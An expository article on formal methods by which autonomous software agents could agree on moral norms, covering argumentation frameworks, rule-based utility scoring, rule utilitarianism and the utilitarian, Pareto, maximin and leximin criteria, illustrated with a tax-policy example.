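# How autonomous agents can reach shared moral norms through argument

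## Background: agents, norms and formal argument

A multi-agent system is a collection of computer programs, or machines controlled by programs, that act on their own and affect one another. Examples include delivery robots on the same pavement and trading programs in the same market. These agents need common rules, including rules about harm, fairness and what one party owes another. Usually a designer writes the rules in advance, but artificial intelligence researchers have also studied systems in which the agents propose rival sets of rules, argue about them and adopt the set that does best by a stated criterion. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea mathematically in *Dialogues on moral theories*, drawing on moral philosophy, welfare economics and the formal study of argument.

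### Agents and norms

Computer scientists do not agree on a single definition of an agent. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties that are a common starting point. An agent works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state (autonomy). It exchanges messages with other agents (social ability), responds in good time to changes in its environment (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). Many researchers use the word in a stronger sense, for systems that their builders also describe in terms of belief, intention and obligation.

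One can consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that somebody wants current. As Wooldridge and Jennings note, this description gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical one; talk of beliefs is useful for systems too complex to describe mechanically in practice. The same caution applies to a statement such as "agent 2 prefers this set of rules". In the formal models, it means only that a function assigns the set a higher number for agent 2.

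"Autonomy" is also a term in moral philosophy. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous being can adopt right and universal rules of conduct for itself, whereas law binds from outside, typically by coercion. Governatori and colleagues draw on both the engineering and the moral sense, since their agents run without human intervention and also decide on the moral rules of their own society. A system can be autonomous in the engineering sense alone; a heating controller, for example, may run unattended for years without any means of revising a rule.

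A norm is a rule about what agents in a society ought, may or may not do. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses a dictionary definition, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", and adds that agents must be able to break a norm. If a programmer makes a forbidden action impossible, the system has a hard limit instead of a norm, and nothing specifies what should happen after a breach. In a normative multi-agent system, as the paper defines it, agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, agents may change them. Norms can come from a legislator, emerge spontaneously or result from negotiation.

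### Moral norms and conventions

A rule against hitting another child is a moral norm, while a rule against wearing pajamas to school is a convention. Both examples come from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews his experiments. From the 1970s on, Turiel and his collaborators asked children whether an act would still be wrong in another school, or if the people in charge had no rule against it. The children typically answered that hitting would still be wrong because of the harm. They generally judged breaches of convention, such as chewing gum in class, to be wrong only if a rule forbade them, and their reasons concerned social expectations, coordination or punishment. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday.

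Many philosophers follow David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) in using "convention" to mean a regularity that agents follow because others do, where another regularity would have served as well. The border between convention and morality is disputed. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of breaches as moral than Turiel's definition allows, and philosophers tried for decades to define morality without reaching a consensus.

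The same rule can also raise questions of both kinds. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) discusses a traffic junction where a norm requires the car on one road to go and forbids the car on the other from going. Which road has priority may be pure convention. But if traffic on the favoured road is heavy, a car on the other may wait arbitrarily long, and then the choice of rule is a matter of fairness.

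Agents that merely copy one another can settle on a convention, and each then has a good reason to keep following it because the others do, but that doesn't show the rule is fair. Turiel's questions raise a harder problem for getting agents to agree on moral norms. If hitting is wrong whatever the people in charge decide, how could a decision among agents make a norm moral? Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that people often speak of discovering moral rules, much as mathematicians discover truths, but leave that idea out of their scope. They adopt a contractualist view, on which a society's moral rules result from deliberation among its members. A reader who rejects contractualism can still use the procedure to choose rules to live by, without claiming that those rules are morally right.

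### Ethics by design and ethics by agreement

*Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) uses "ethics by design" for every method in which the designer knows beforehand what obligations, constraints or values the machine should have. Ronald Arkin's architecture for military robots, for example, checked each plan against the laws of war. Louise Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which searches through a system's possible states, to verify that a chosen plan never leads to a morally repugnant state. David Abel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Even there, the designer determines the ethics, because someone has to write the function that defines what is worth achieving.

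Nallur and Collier object that all these methods assume one machine acting on one party. In a care home, several robots with different jobs may look after the same residents. On a road, self-driving cars from competing companies meet one another and pedestrians. Each machine has only part of the information and depends on the others to complete its task, so the joint result can be bad even if no single machine did anything wrong. Several actors share responsibility for such a result, and current ethical theories give little help in assigning it to any one of them. A designer who wanted to prevent it would have to foresee every way the machines might interact, and each machine might have a different moral theory built in. Nallur and Collier therefore want the agents to develop their code of conduct (permissions, obligations and prohibitions) through repeated interaction.

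Shared responsibility is a stronger objection to designing machines one at a time than to design in general. A public authority could write one code for all the robots in a care home, as it writes one set of traffic rules for all drivers. Nallur and Collier object to a common code for other reasons. People have never agreed on a single ethics, and moral standards change over time even within one culture. Any fixed code will fit some places badly and go out of date, so they would rather design the process by which codes arise. They grant that designing a code in advance may be acceptable where ethicists agree on the right behaviour and the patterns of interaction are well known.

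Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents play many rounds of different games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents recognise one another from game to game, simulate the consequences of their actions, and propose rules of behaviour that others accept or reject. Whatever code persists among a majority of the agents is the ethics of that society. Nallur and Collier reported no results, and their plan has gaps. Their agents never deviate from a code they have agreed to, so the plan leaves out the violations that Boella and colleagues regard as essential to norms. The outcome also depends on each agent's negotiating strength, so a weak agent may have to accept a bad bargain.

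Agents may also agree on something bad. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that a society of agents might settle on a code that is stable but "not palatable to human beings". They suggest using a formal grammar to stop the evolutionary process from generating certain codes. People would have to write that grammar and know in advance what to exclude, so the approach would still rely partly on ethics by design. Mashayekhi and colleagues also point out that the norms that arise in a society do not always benefit its members.

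Choosing by a stated criterion partly answers the objection. If the rule is to favour the worst-off agent, for example, negotiating strength no longer openly decides the outcome, and an observer can check whether the choice followed the rule. But somebody must still supply the criterion and the scores it uses. People whom no agent in the society represents have no score, so a code that harms them can rank first under any of the usual criteria.

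### Arguments and attacks

Agents that argue need a way to decide which arguments to accept after considering all the objections. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced the approach that a large body of later research builds on. He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which others. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the wording or internal structure of the arguments.

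Let S be some set of arguments taken from a framework. Four definitions then lead to a verdict:

- S is **conflict-free** if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S **defends** an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, S contains an argument that attacks the attacker.
- S is a **complete extension** if it is conflict-free and contains exactly the arguments that it defends.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.

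Suppose a resident of a care home has fallen, and the robots on duty disagree about whether to tell her daughter. One argues that they should, because the resident consented to such reports (argument C). Another replies that the consent no longer holds, because the resident withdrew it last week (argument B). A third answers that she did not withdraw it, because the note recording the withdrawal belongs to another resident's file (argument A). So A attacks B, and B attacks C.

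Nothing attacks A, so every set defends it, even the empty set. A attacks B, which attacks C, so {A} defends C. No set defends B, because nothing attacks A. The set {A, C} is conflict-free and contains exactly the arguments it defends, so it is a complete extension. It is also the only one. The empty set defends A without containing it, and {A} defends C without containing it. {B} and {C} both leave out A, and every other set contains an argument that attacks another member. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, so the robots accept that they should tell the daughter.

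The same procedure works for any finite framework. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set and apply F again and again until nothing changes:

F(∅) = {A}, F({A}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

The verdict holds only for the arguments made so far. If another robot adds an argument D, that the note is in the right file and only the label is wrong, then D attacks A. A and C are now rejected, B is reinstated, and the grounded extension becomes {D, B}. Dung describes his theory as an account of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Supporters of an accepted argument can defend it against every attack so far, but it may still be false if nobody has thought of the right objection.

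The grounded extension can be empty. Dung uses a textbook example with two arguments that attack each other, one that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other that he was no pacifist because he was a Republican. The sets {Quaker argument} and {Republican argument} are both complete extensions, so a bolder reasoner may accept either. The empty set is also a complete extension, and because it is the smallest, it is the grounded one. *On the acceptability of arguments: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, has an example closer to morals. Two arguments about the health effects of a vegetarian diet attack each other, as do two about whether animals have rights, and the argument for animal rights also attacks the health argument against the diet. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is again empty, while a less cautious standard allows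 three different verdicts. Moral disputes in which each side has a reply to the other can easily take this form, and the grounded extension then includes neither side's arguments unless something else, such as a priority between rules, removes some of the attacks.

### Scoring a set of rules

In the framework of Governatori and colleagues, this kind of argument takes place within each proposed moral theory, which is a set of rules with a priority relation that determines which rule prevails when two conflict. The grounded extension determines which conclusions the theory supports, and those conclusions, or the rules behind them, can then be given a value for each agent. The choice between rival theories is based on these values.

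A utility vector is a list of numbers measuring how good a moral theory is for each agent. Governatori and colleagues put the total first. In their example of a society with a well-paid agent, a tax evader and an agent on a low income, the theory in force at the start has the vector [5, 3, 1, 1], where 5 is the total, 3 is the utility for the well-paid agent and 1 is the utility for each of the others.

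Ranking such vectors requires a criterion, since a theory that is better for one agent may be worse for another. The utilitarian criterion selects a theory with the largest total utility. The Pareto criterion selects a theory if no alternative is at least as good for every agent and better for some agent. The maximin criterion, which Governatori and colleagues take from John Rawls's theory of justice, selects a theory that maximizes the worst-off agent's utility.

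## From a set of moral rules to a utility for each agent

To compare moral theories by their utility vectors, agents first need to know which rules of each theory prevail and how good or bad the result is for each agent. Governatori and colleagues write a moral theory as a pair T = (R, ≻), where R is the set of rules and ≻ is a priority relation they call superiority. If r1 ≻ r2, then r1 prevails when the two rules conflict.

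Every rule has the form

ψ₁, …, ψₙ ⇒ φ

which reads "if ψ₁ to ψₙ all hold, then normally φ". Each letter stands for a literal, which is a simple statement or the negation of one. A rule may have no conditions at all (n = 0), and then it applies everywhere unless another rule defeats it.

The notation has no symbol for "ought", so whoever writes the theory has to decide whether the conclusion "high earners do not pay a higher rate of tax" means that the state must not charge the higher rate or only that it need not. By contrast, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) gives every norm an operator (obligation, permission or prohibition), an addressee and an action.

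### Chaining rules into arguments

Take a theory with two conflicting tax rules and a third rule that depends on the first:

- r1: ⇒ t. High earners pay a higher rate of tax.
- r2: ⇒ ¬t. High earners do not pay a higher rate of tax.
- r3: t ⇒ b. If high earners pay a higher rate, people on low incomes receive a benefit.

An argument starts from rules without conditions and can then apply further rules to their conclusions. This theory yields three arguments. A₁ uses only r1 and concludes t, A₂ uses only r2 and concludes ¬t, and A₃ applies r3 after A₁ and concludes b. A₁ is a sub-argument of A₃, and every argument is also a sub-argument of itself.

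An argument Y attacks an argument X if

1. Y's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of some sub-argument X′ of X, and
2. the last rule of X′ is not superior to the last rule of Y.

If neither tax rule is superior, A₁ and A₂ attack each other. A₂ also attacks A₃, because A₃ depends on t, even though no rule in the theory conflicts with r3 itself. Priorities can only remove attacks. If r1 ≻ r2, both of A₂'s attacks fail, but A₁ still attacks A₂.

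The definition allows a theory to contain both r1 ≻ r2 and r2 ≻ r1. A₁ and A₂ then cannot attack each other, so the theory supports both the higher rate and its opposite. To prevent this, the definition must require that no two rules are each superior to the other.

### Scoring by rules

Governatori and colleagues count an argument as justified if it belongs to the grounded extension, the cautious verdict on a dispute. The utility vector of a theory for n agents is

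U(T) = [U₀(T), U₁(T), …, Uₙ(T)]

where U₀(T) is the total and Uᵢ(T) is the utility for agent i. One way to fill in the vector is to give each rule a value for each agent. Write vᵢ(r, T) for the value of rule r to agent i when r belongs to theory T. This value is a non-zero whole number if at least one justified argument uses r, and zero otherwise. Then

Uᵢ(T) = Σ vᵢ(r, T), summed over all rules r in R.

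Take again the society of a well-paid agent, a tax evader and an agent on a low income, and suppose that the rules have these values when justified arguments use them:

| Rule | Agent 1 (well-paid) | Agent 2 (tax evader) | Agent 3 (low income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| r2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| r3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers are illustrative. The evader loses little from the higher rate because it hides much of its income, and the benefit helps the two richer agents slightly because it reduces the hardship around them.

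If r1 is superior, A₁ and A₃ are justified, so r1 and r3 count. Agent 1 gets −3 + 1 = −2, agent 2 gets −1 + 1 = 0, and agent 3 gets 2 + 4 = 6. If r2 is superior, only A₂ is justified and only r2 counts. With no priority, every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty, so neither tax rule counts, and neither does r3, which depends on r1.

| Priority | Justified arguments | Utility vector (total first) |
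|---|---|---|
| r1 ≻ r2 | A₁, A₃ | [4, −2, 0, 6] |
| r2 ≻ r1 | A₂ | [2, 2, 1, −1] |
| none | none | [0, 0, 0, 0] |

The zeros in the last row can change which theory ranks first. Under the maximin criterion, the undecided theory ranks above both others because its worst-off agent has 0 instead of −2 or −1. But a society with no agreed rule still taxes high earners at some rate, which affects its members. The scores therefore make sense only if zero represents what would happen without any rule and every other number measures a gain or loss relative to that outcome. If high earners would keep paying the ordinary rate without r2, then r2 changes nothing and its values should be zero, but the formula requires a non-zero number for any rule in use.

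An unresolved conflict need not leave a theory empty. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches weights to the facts of a case but deliberately attaches none to ethical principles. In its implementation, an attack is as strong as the weakest fact behind it, and a user can ignore attacks up to a chosen strength. Suppose r1 rested on a well-documented shortage of public money, and r2 on a doubtful forecast that high earners would leave the country. A user willing to ignore attacks as weak as that forecast could accept A₁ and A₃. A person makes the final choice and can see how strong an objection each answer overrides.

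### Scoring by conclusions

Governatori and colleagues also describe a method that gives values to the states of affairs a theory supports. Let E(T) be the set of conclusions of justified arguments. (As printed, their formula admits a statement only if every justified argument concludes it, which must be a slip for "some justified argument".) Let λᵢ(l, E(T)) be the value of conclusion l to agent i, given everything else in E(T). They leave open how to combine these values. With a simple sum,

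Uᵢ(T) = Σ λᵢ(l, E(T)), summed over all conclusions l in E(T).

If t, ¬t and b have the same values as r1, r2 and r3, both methods produce the vectors in the table. The methods can give different results when two rules lead to the same conclusion. For example, a new rule r4: ⇒ b might grant the benefit whatever the tax rate and have the same values as r3. If r1 is superior, two justified arguments now conclude b, but people still receive the benefit only once. Scoring by conclusions gives [4, −2, 0, 6] as before, while scoring by rules gives [10, −1, 1, 10]. An agent could exploit scoring by rules by proposing its favourite benefit under several differently worded rules.

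Scoring by conclusions is safer here, though it can also count a good twice if "receives a benefit" and "has more money" are separate conclusions. It may miss burdens that depend on the rule rather than the result, such as the effort of complying with it.

### Rule utilitarianism and general compliance

Governatori and colleagues suggest interpreting a theory's utility as the consequence for society if all agents conformed to its norms. The idea comes from rule utilitarianism, and they draw mainly on the economist John Harsanyi. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), Harsanyi defines act utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if it produces the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. For a rule utilitarian, an action is right if it conforms to the correct moral rule, which is the one that would yield the highest expected social utility if all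 morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations.

Suppose a taxpayer could do more good with the money they owe than the treasury would. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given. One unpaid bill hardly affects public services, so keeping the money may be right. A rule utilitarian must assume that all utilitarians in the same position will do the same, and count the loss of all their taxes.

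Conformity by all agents is a stronger assumption than Harsanyi's conformity by all morally motivated people, and it makes rules about punishment hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), which covers the wider family of theories that judge rules by their consequences, imagines a world where everyone obeys the rules against stealing and lying and knows that everyone else does. Rules about punishment would bring little or no benefit there but would still take effort to learn, so the theory would not include them. By the same reasoning, a society where everyone complies does not need penalties for tax evasion. Yet the rival theories in the tax example of Governatori and colleagues differ in how they treat evasion, with severe punishment under one and an amnesty under another. The scores in that example make sense only if some agents break the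 rules, as Boella and colleagues say agents must be able to do.

One remedy is to judge a code by what would happen if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. The encyclopedia entry defends a figure of around 90%, but grants that any precise percentage is somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that the result also depends on what the remaining 10% believe and do. Enforcement matters less if their code closely resembles the majority's than if the two often clash.

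Another remedy is to judge a code by the effects of teaching it to everyone, including the burden of the teaching. In the entry's example, a simple code A is worth n once people accept it, and a demanding code B is worth n + 5. If getting people to internalise the code reduces that value by 1 for A and by 7 for B, A is better, at n − 1 against n − 2. This argument has less force for software, because copying a code into another program takes very little effort.

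The difficulty of teaching rules also matters for an old objection to rule utilitarianism. Wherever following "don't steal" would do less good than stealing, a rule with an exception for that case seems better, and after enough exceptions the theory recommends the same acts as act utilitarianism. The superiority relation makes exceptions easy to write, since each one is another rule that outranks the general one. Defenders of rule utilitarianism reply that long lists of exceptions are hard to learn and easy to abuse, and that people stop trusting one another when everyone has an excuse for breaking the rules. A score based only on compliance ignores these problems, so it would favour theories with ever more exceptions.

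### Where the numbers come from

Even after deciding what the numbers should measure, we still need a way to obtain them. Governatori and colleagues take the functions vᵢ and λᵢ as given and say that they do not commit to any specific theory of utility. Similarly, according to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value, but typically overlook how to define them mathematically.

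In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) criticise Serramia and colleagues for feeding such scores into an algorithm without further justification. They prefer to measure the effects of norms. The designer defines the variables that describe a society, writes norms with adjustable settings, and chooses a measurable stand-in for each value. In tax policy, the stand-in for equality could be how effectively wealth is redistributed. An algorithm then searches for the settings with the best outcomes. Their running example is a model society that collects and redistributes taxes.

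The same kind of simulation could fill in a utility vector by recording how well off each agent is at the end. The result would still depend on the model and the chosen measures, and Montes and Sierra give the designer complete control over what the values mean. Their tax example leaves out how agents decide whether to comply, so it cannot show how much penalties would deter evasion.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, proposes that the agents make the estimates themselves. Before adopting a new norm, an agent predicts its effects and grades the predicted outcome against goals that a human designer has supplied. Different agents may have different goals for the same value. This approach suits a dialogue better than an outside algorithm does, but two agents may disagree about a norm's effects as well as its worth. An agent that reports its own gains and losses also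 has an incentive to exaggerate them, and the framework of Governatori and colleagues provides no way to check these reports.

Agents that act for people could try to learn the utilities from human choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that people can rank options by how well they fit a value, even though the numerical function behind the ranking is unknown or hard to elicit. It also lets each agent have its own function for combining several values into one score, which matters because users may give the same values different weights (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). But a ranking fixes only the order of the scores. If somebody prefers theory X to Y and Y to Z, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 both fit, and the choice between them could easily decide which theory has the largest total.

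### Adding up rules that interact

Adding the scores of single rules may be a mistake, even when each score is reliable. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) scores a set of norms by adding the utility of the values that each norm supports, on the assumption that the values are unrelated. Serramia and colleagues also add the scores of single norms, but they forbid certain combinations. In their airport border control example, one norm lets all passengers cross freely, another obliges them to register their passports, and a third obliges them to fill in a form. The first is incompatible with the other two, and the last two are substitutes, so the authority may adopt only one of the three. It also may not adopt a norm for all passengers together with the same norm for visitors, because the general norm already covers visitors.

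For each forbidden pair of norms i and j, the program includes the constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, where xᵢ is 1 if the authority adopts norm i and 0 otherwise. Such a constraint would keep the program from counting the same benefit twice for r3 and r4, but it can't represent the extra value of two norms that are worth more together than separately.

The argument-based scoring of Governatori and colleagues handles some interactions between rules. It allows conflicting rules into a theory and uses priorities to decide between them, and it counts r3 only if the higher tax rate it depends on is justified. But suppose a ban on tax evasion is worth 1 by itself, regular audits are worth 0 by themselves, and the two together are worth 5. Adding a fixed value for each rule can't give the right total in all three cases.

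Because vᵢ(r, T) depends on the whole theory, we can give the ban and the audits higher values when they occur together. The formula then works, but we can no longer infer a rule's value in one theory from its value in another. Twenty rules can form more than a million sets, even if we ignore priorities among them. And if the values may change freely from theory to theory, we can choose them to add up to almost any total, so writing the utility as a sum barely constrains it.

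Montes and Sierra instead score the whole set of norms first, then divide that score among the norms. They use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages what a norm adds over every order in which the norms could be introduced. The ban adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The audits add 0 or 4, so theirs is 2. The two values add up to the total of 5, but calculating them requires scoring every combination of norms first. Harsanyi similarly notes that the alternatives a rule utilitarian compares are, on closer analysis, comprehensive moral codes. This leaves little reason to expect each rule to have a value of its own.

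### A total that need not be the sum

Governatori and colleagues offer two ways to set the total U₀(T). The first computes it from the individual utilities, for instance by adding them. The second gives each rule a separate value for society as a whole, v₀(r, T), and combines those values without using the individual utilities. They don't argue for the second option, and in their tax example every total is the sum of the individual utilities.

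A separate total could include effects on people who are not among the agents, such as neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. But Harsanyi's work gives it little support. *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (Harsanyi, 1977) argues that social utility should be defined in terms of individual preferences. *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game* (Molavi Vasséi) summarises his best-known theorem, in which social welfare is a weighted average of all individual utilities, given certain conditions on how people form their personal and moral preferences. With equal weights and a fixed number of agents, that average ranks theories in the same order as the sum.

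If the total is independent of the individual utilities, the utilitarian criterion can also select a theory that is worse for every agent. For example, it would prefer [9, 1, 1, 1] to [6, 2, 2, 2]. This can't happen with a plain sum, because any change that benefits some agents and harms none raises the total. Giving the neighbours their own entries in the vector would be a more transparent way to count them, and the Pareto and maximin criteria would then take account of them too.

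## The utilitarian, Pareto and maximin criteria compared

Governatori and colleagues define three criteria for choosing among theories by their utility vectors. In this section, the total U₀(T) is always the plain sum of the individual utilities Uᵢ(T). Within a given set of theories, T* is

- **utilitarian optimal** if no theory T in the set has U₀(T) > U₀(T*);
- **Pareto optimal** if no T in the set has Uᵢ(T) ≥ Uᵢ(T*) for every agent i and Uᵢ(T) > Uᵢ(T*) for at least one;
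- **maximin optimal** if no T in the set has min Uᵢ(T) > min Uᵢ(T*), where min Uᵢ(T) is the utility of the agent who does worst under T.

These definitions only rule out theories, so more than one may remain. The result also depends on which theories are proposed, since one that is optimal among three may no longer be optimal when a fourth is added. Under maximin, the worst-off agent may differ between theories.

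### The tax example

In the tax example, agent 1 is well paid, agent 2 evades tax and agent 3 has a low income. T0 is the current theory, and the agents propose three others.

| Theory | Main content | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | slightly higher taxes on the rich, severe punishment for evasion, subsidies for the poor | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
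| T2 | slightly higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, prison for tax fraud cut from five years to three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| T3 | an amnesty for tax evasion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The utilitarian criterion picks T1, which has the largest total, and maximin picks T2, where nobody has less than 2. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto criterion picks T3, but this does not follow from their definition. A move from T3 to T1 or T2 helps agent 3 and hurts the other two. A move from T1 to T2 helps agent 2 and hurts agent 3. So no proposal is at least as good as another for everyone, and all three are Pareto optimal.

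T3 stands out only in comparison with T0. It is the one proposal that is a Pareto improvement on the current theory, because agent 2 gains 2 and nobody loses, whereas T1 and T2 each cost agent 1 one unit. The authors probably had this in mind. (Their printed definition of a Pareto improvement has its inequality signs the wrong way round, so that, read literally, T0 would improve on T3.)

The two readings lead to very different procedures. A society that accepts only Pareto improvements gives every agent a veto, and its choice depends on where it starts. If T1 were the current theory, agent 3 would block every alternative because it would lose from each one. If the society starts from T0, the only reform that no agent would veto is an amnesty that benefits only the tax evader.

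Pareto optimality does not favour any starting point, but it often rules out too few outcomes. When agents divide a fixed sum and each wants more of it, every division that distributes the whole sum is Pareto optimal, including one that gives everything to a single agent.

Because a Pareto improvement always raises a plain sum, a theory with the largest total must be Pareto optimal. Maximin gives no such guarantee.

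### Ties under maximin, and leximin

If one theory has utilities (2, 2, 2) and another has (2, 5, 9), both are maximin optimal because the worst-off agent has 2 in each. A society that follows maximin may therefore pick either, even though the second theory is better for two agents and worse for none. Similarly, in the tax example, T0 and T3 both have a lowest utility of 1, so by maximin the amnesty is no improvement on the current rules.

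Leximin, short for lexical maximin, breaks these ties. It compares the worst-off agents first. If they have the same utility, it compares the next worst off, and so on up to the best off. For example, it ranks (2, 5, 9) above (2, 2, 2) because the worst-off agents both have 2, but the second-worst-off agent has 5 in the first vector and 2 in the second. Leximin matches agents by rank, so the second-worst-off agent in one theory may be a different agent from the second-worst-off in the other. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) credits the definition to the economist Amartya Sen.

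Leximin ranks a Pareto improvement above the theory it improves on. If T is at least as good as T′ for every agent and better for at least one, then T's sorted vector is at least as high as that of T′ in every position and higher in at least one. T is therefore higher in the first position where the two vectors differ, so leximin ranks it above T′.

The sorted vectors of the four tax theories are (2, 2, 2) for T2, (1, 3, 3) for T3, (1, 1, 3) for T0 and (0, 2, 6) for T1, and leximin ranks them in that order. The utilitarian order is T1, T3, T2, T0. T1 has the highest total utility but ranks last by leximin, below even the current rules (T0). The amnesty (T3) ranks second in both orders.

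Leximin differs from maximin only in how it breaks ties, so it keeps maximin's most controversial feature. It ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1.99, 100, 100) because the worst-off agent gets slightly less under the second theory.

### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one agent's utility, or gain in utility, is larger than another's. The Pareto criterion requires none, since it uses only each agent's own ranking of the theories. To prefer T1 to T2 by total utility, we have to compare gains, claiming that agent 3's gain of 4 units outweighs agent 2's loss of 2. Maximin requires us to compare levels instead, and we prefer T2 by claiming that agent 2, with 0 under T1, is worse off than anyone with 2 under T2.

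One can see what each criterion relies on by changing the numbers in ways that leave every agent's own ranking intact.

| Change to the utilities | Utilitarian choice | Maximin choice | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | T1 | T2 | T1, T2, T3 |
| divide agent 3's by 3 | T3 | T2 | T1, T2, T3 |
| multiply agent 3's by 3 | T1 | T3 | T1, T2, T3 |
| add 2 to agent 3's | T1 | T3 | T1, T2, T3 |
| take the square root of everyone's | T3 | T2 | T1, T2, T3 |

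If we divide agent 3's utilities by 3, T1 becomes (2, 0, 2), with a total of 4, and T3 becomes (3, 3, ⅓), with a total of 6⅓. If we multiply them by 3 instead, T3 becomes (3, 3, 3) and has the highest minimum. Adding 2 to agent 3's utility under every theory raises all the totals equally, so the utilitarian choice stays the same, but agent 3 no longer has less than the others under T3. Taking the square root of every number keeps all the levels in the same order, so the maximin choice stays the same, but it shrinks large gains more than small ones, and agent 3's 6 under T1 becomes about 2.4.

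But the disagreement between the utilitarian and maximin criteria is not only about units. Suppose we multiply each agent's utilities by its own positive weight. T2 then has a larger total than T1 only if agent 2's weight is more than twice agent 3's, and a larger total than T3 only if agent 3's weight exceeds those of agents 1 and 2 combined. These conditions cannot both hold, so no choice of units makes T2 the utilitarian choice. No choice of units makes T1 the maximin choice either, because agent 2's utility there stays at zero.

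Agents who report their own utilities can exploit both kinds of comparison. Agent 1 does best under T3. Under the utilitarian criterion, it can get T3 by exaggerating how much is at stake for it. If it triples all its numbers, T3 has a total of 13 and T1 has 12. Under maximin, it can get T3 by understating how well off it is. If it subtracts 2 from all its numbers, the lowest utilities under T1, T2 and T3 are 0, 0 and 1, so T3 wins again.

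Governatori and colleagues say little about what makes the agents' utilities comparable. Their general definition takes all utilities from one ordered set of values. That is enough for maximin if the same value stands for the same level of welfare in every agent, but the utilitarian sum also needs a common unit. Some criteria, such as the Nash product, don't need one. The Nash product multiplies the agents' gains over a fixed fallback outcome, so changing one agent's unit never affects the choice.

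### The axioms that separate utilitarianism from leximin

The table tries only a few changes on one example. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove general results about which rules survive which changes. They imagine an ethical observer who knows every individual's utility in at least three possible states of society, and who wants a rule that turns any such set of utilities into a complete ranking of the states. They consider five conditions on the rule:

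- Independence: the ranking of two states depends only on the utilities in those two states.
- Strong Pareto: a state that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone ranks higher.
- Anonymity: swapping the individuals' names changes nothing.
- Separability: individuals who are indifferent between all the states have no influence on the ranking.
- Minimal equity: the rule is not leximax, the reverse of leximin, which starts with the best-off individual.

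Utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy all five conditions. A further condition, on the comparisons the observer can make, separates them. It lists the changes to the numbers that must leave the ranking unchanged.

If the observer can make no interpersonal comparisons, each individual's utilities can be rescaled separately, provided that individual's own ranking stays the same. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then implies that the only rules satisfying independence and strong Pareto are dictatorships, in which the ranking follows one individual's strict preferences whatever the others want. The Pareto criterion avoids this result only because it leaves some pairs, such as T1 and T2, unranked.

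If the observer can compare gains but not levels, we can add a different constant to each individual's utilities without changing the ranking. Independence, strong Pareto and anonymity then leave utilitarianism as the only possible rule. The proof, which d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt from the mathematician John Milnor, derives addition from axioms that don't mention it. For example, T1, with utilities (2, 0, 6), has the same total as an imaginary theory with (3, 3, 2). Under anonymity, we can sort each vector, and we can also subtract the same constant from the same position in both.

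1. Sort: (0, 2, 6) and (2, 3, 3).
2. Subtract 0, 2 and 3 from the three places: (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 0).
3. Sort again: (0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 2).
4. Subtract 0, 0 and 2: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).
5. Sort once more, and the two vectors are identical.

The rule must therefore rank T1 and the imaginary theory equally. By strong Pareto, (3, 3, 2) is better than T3's (3, 3, 1), so T1 is better than T3. The same steps work for any two vectors with equal sums.

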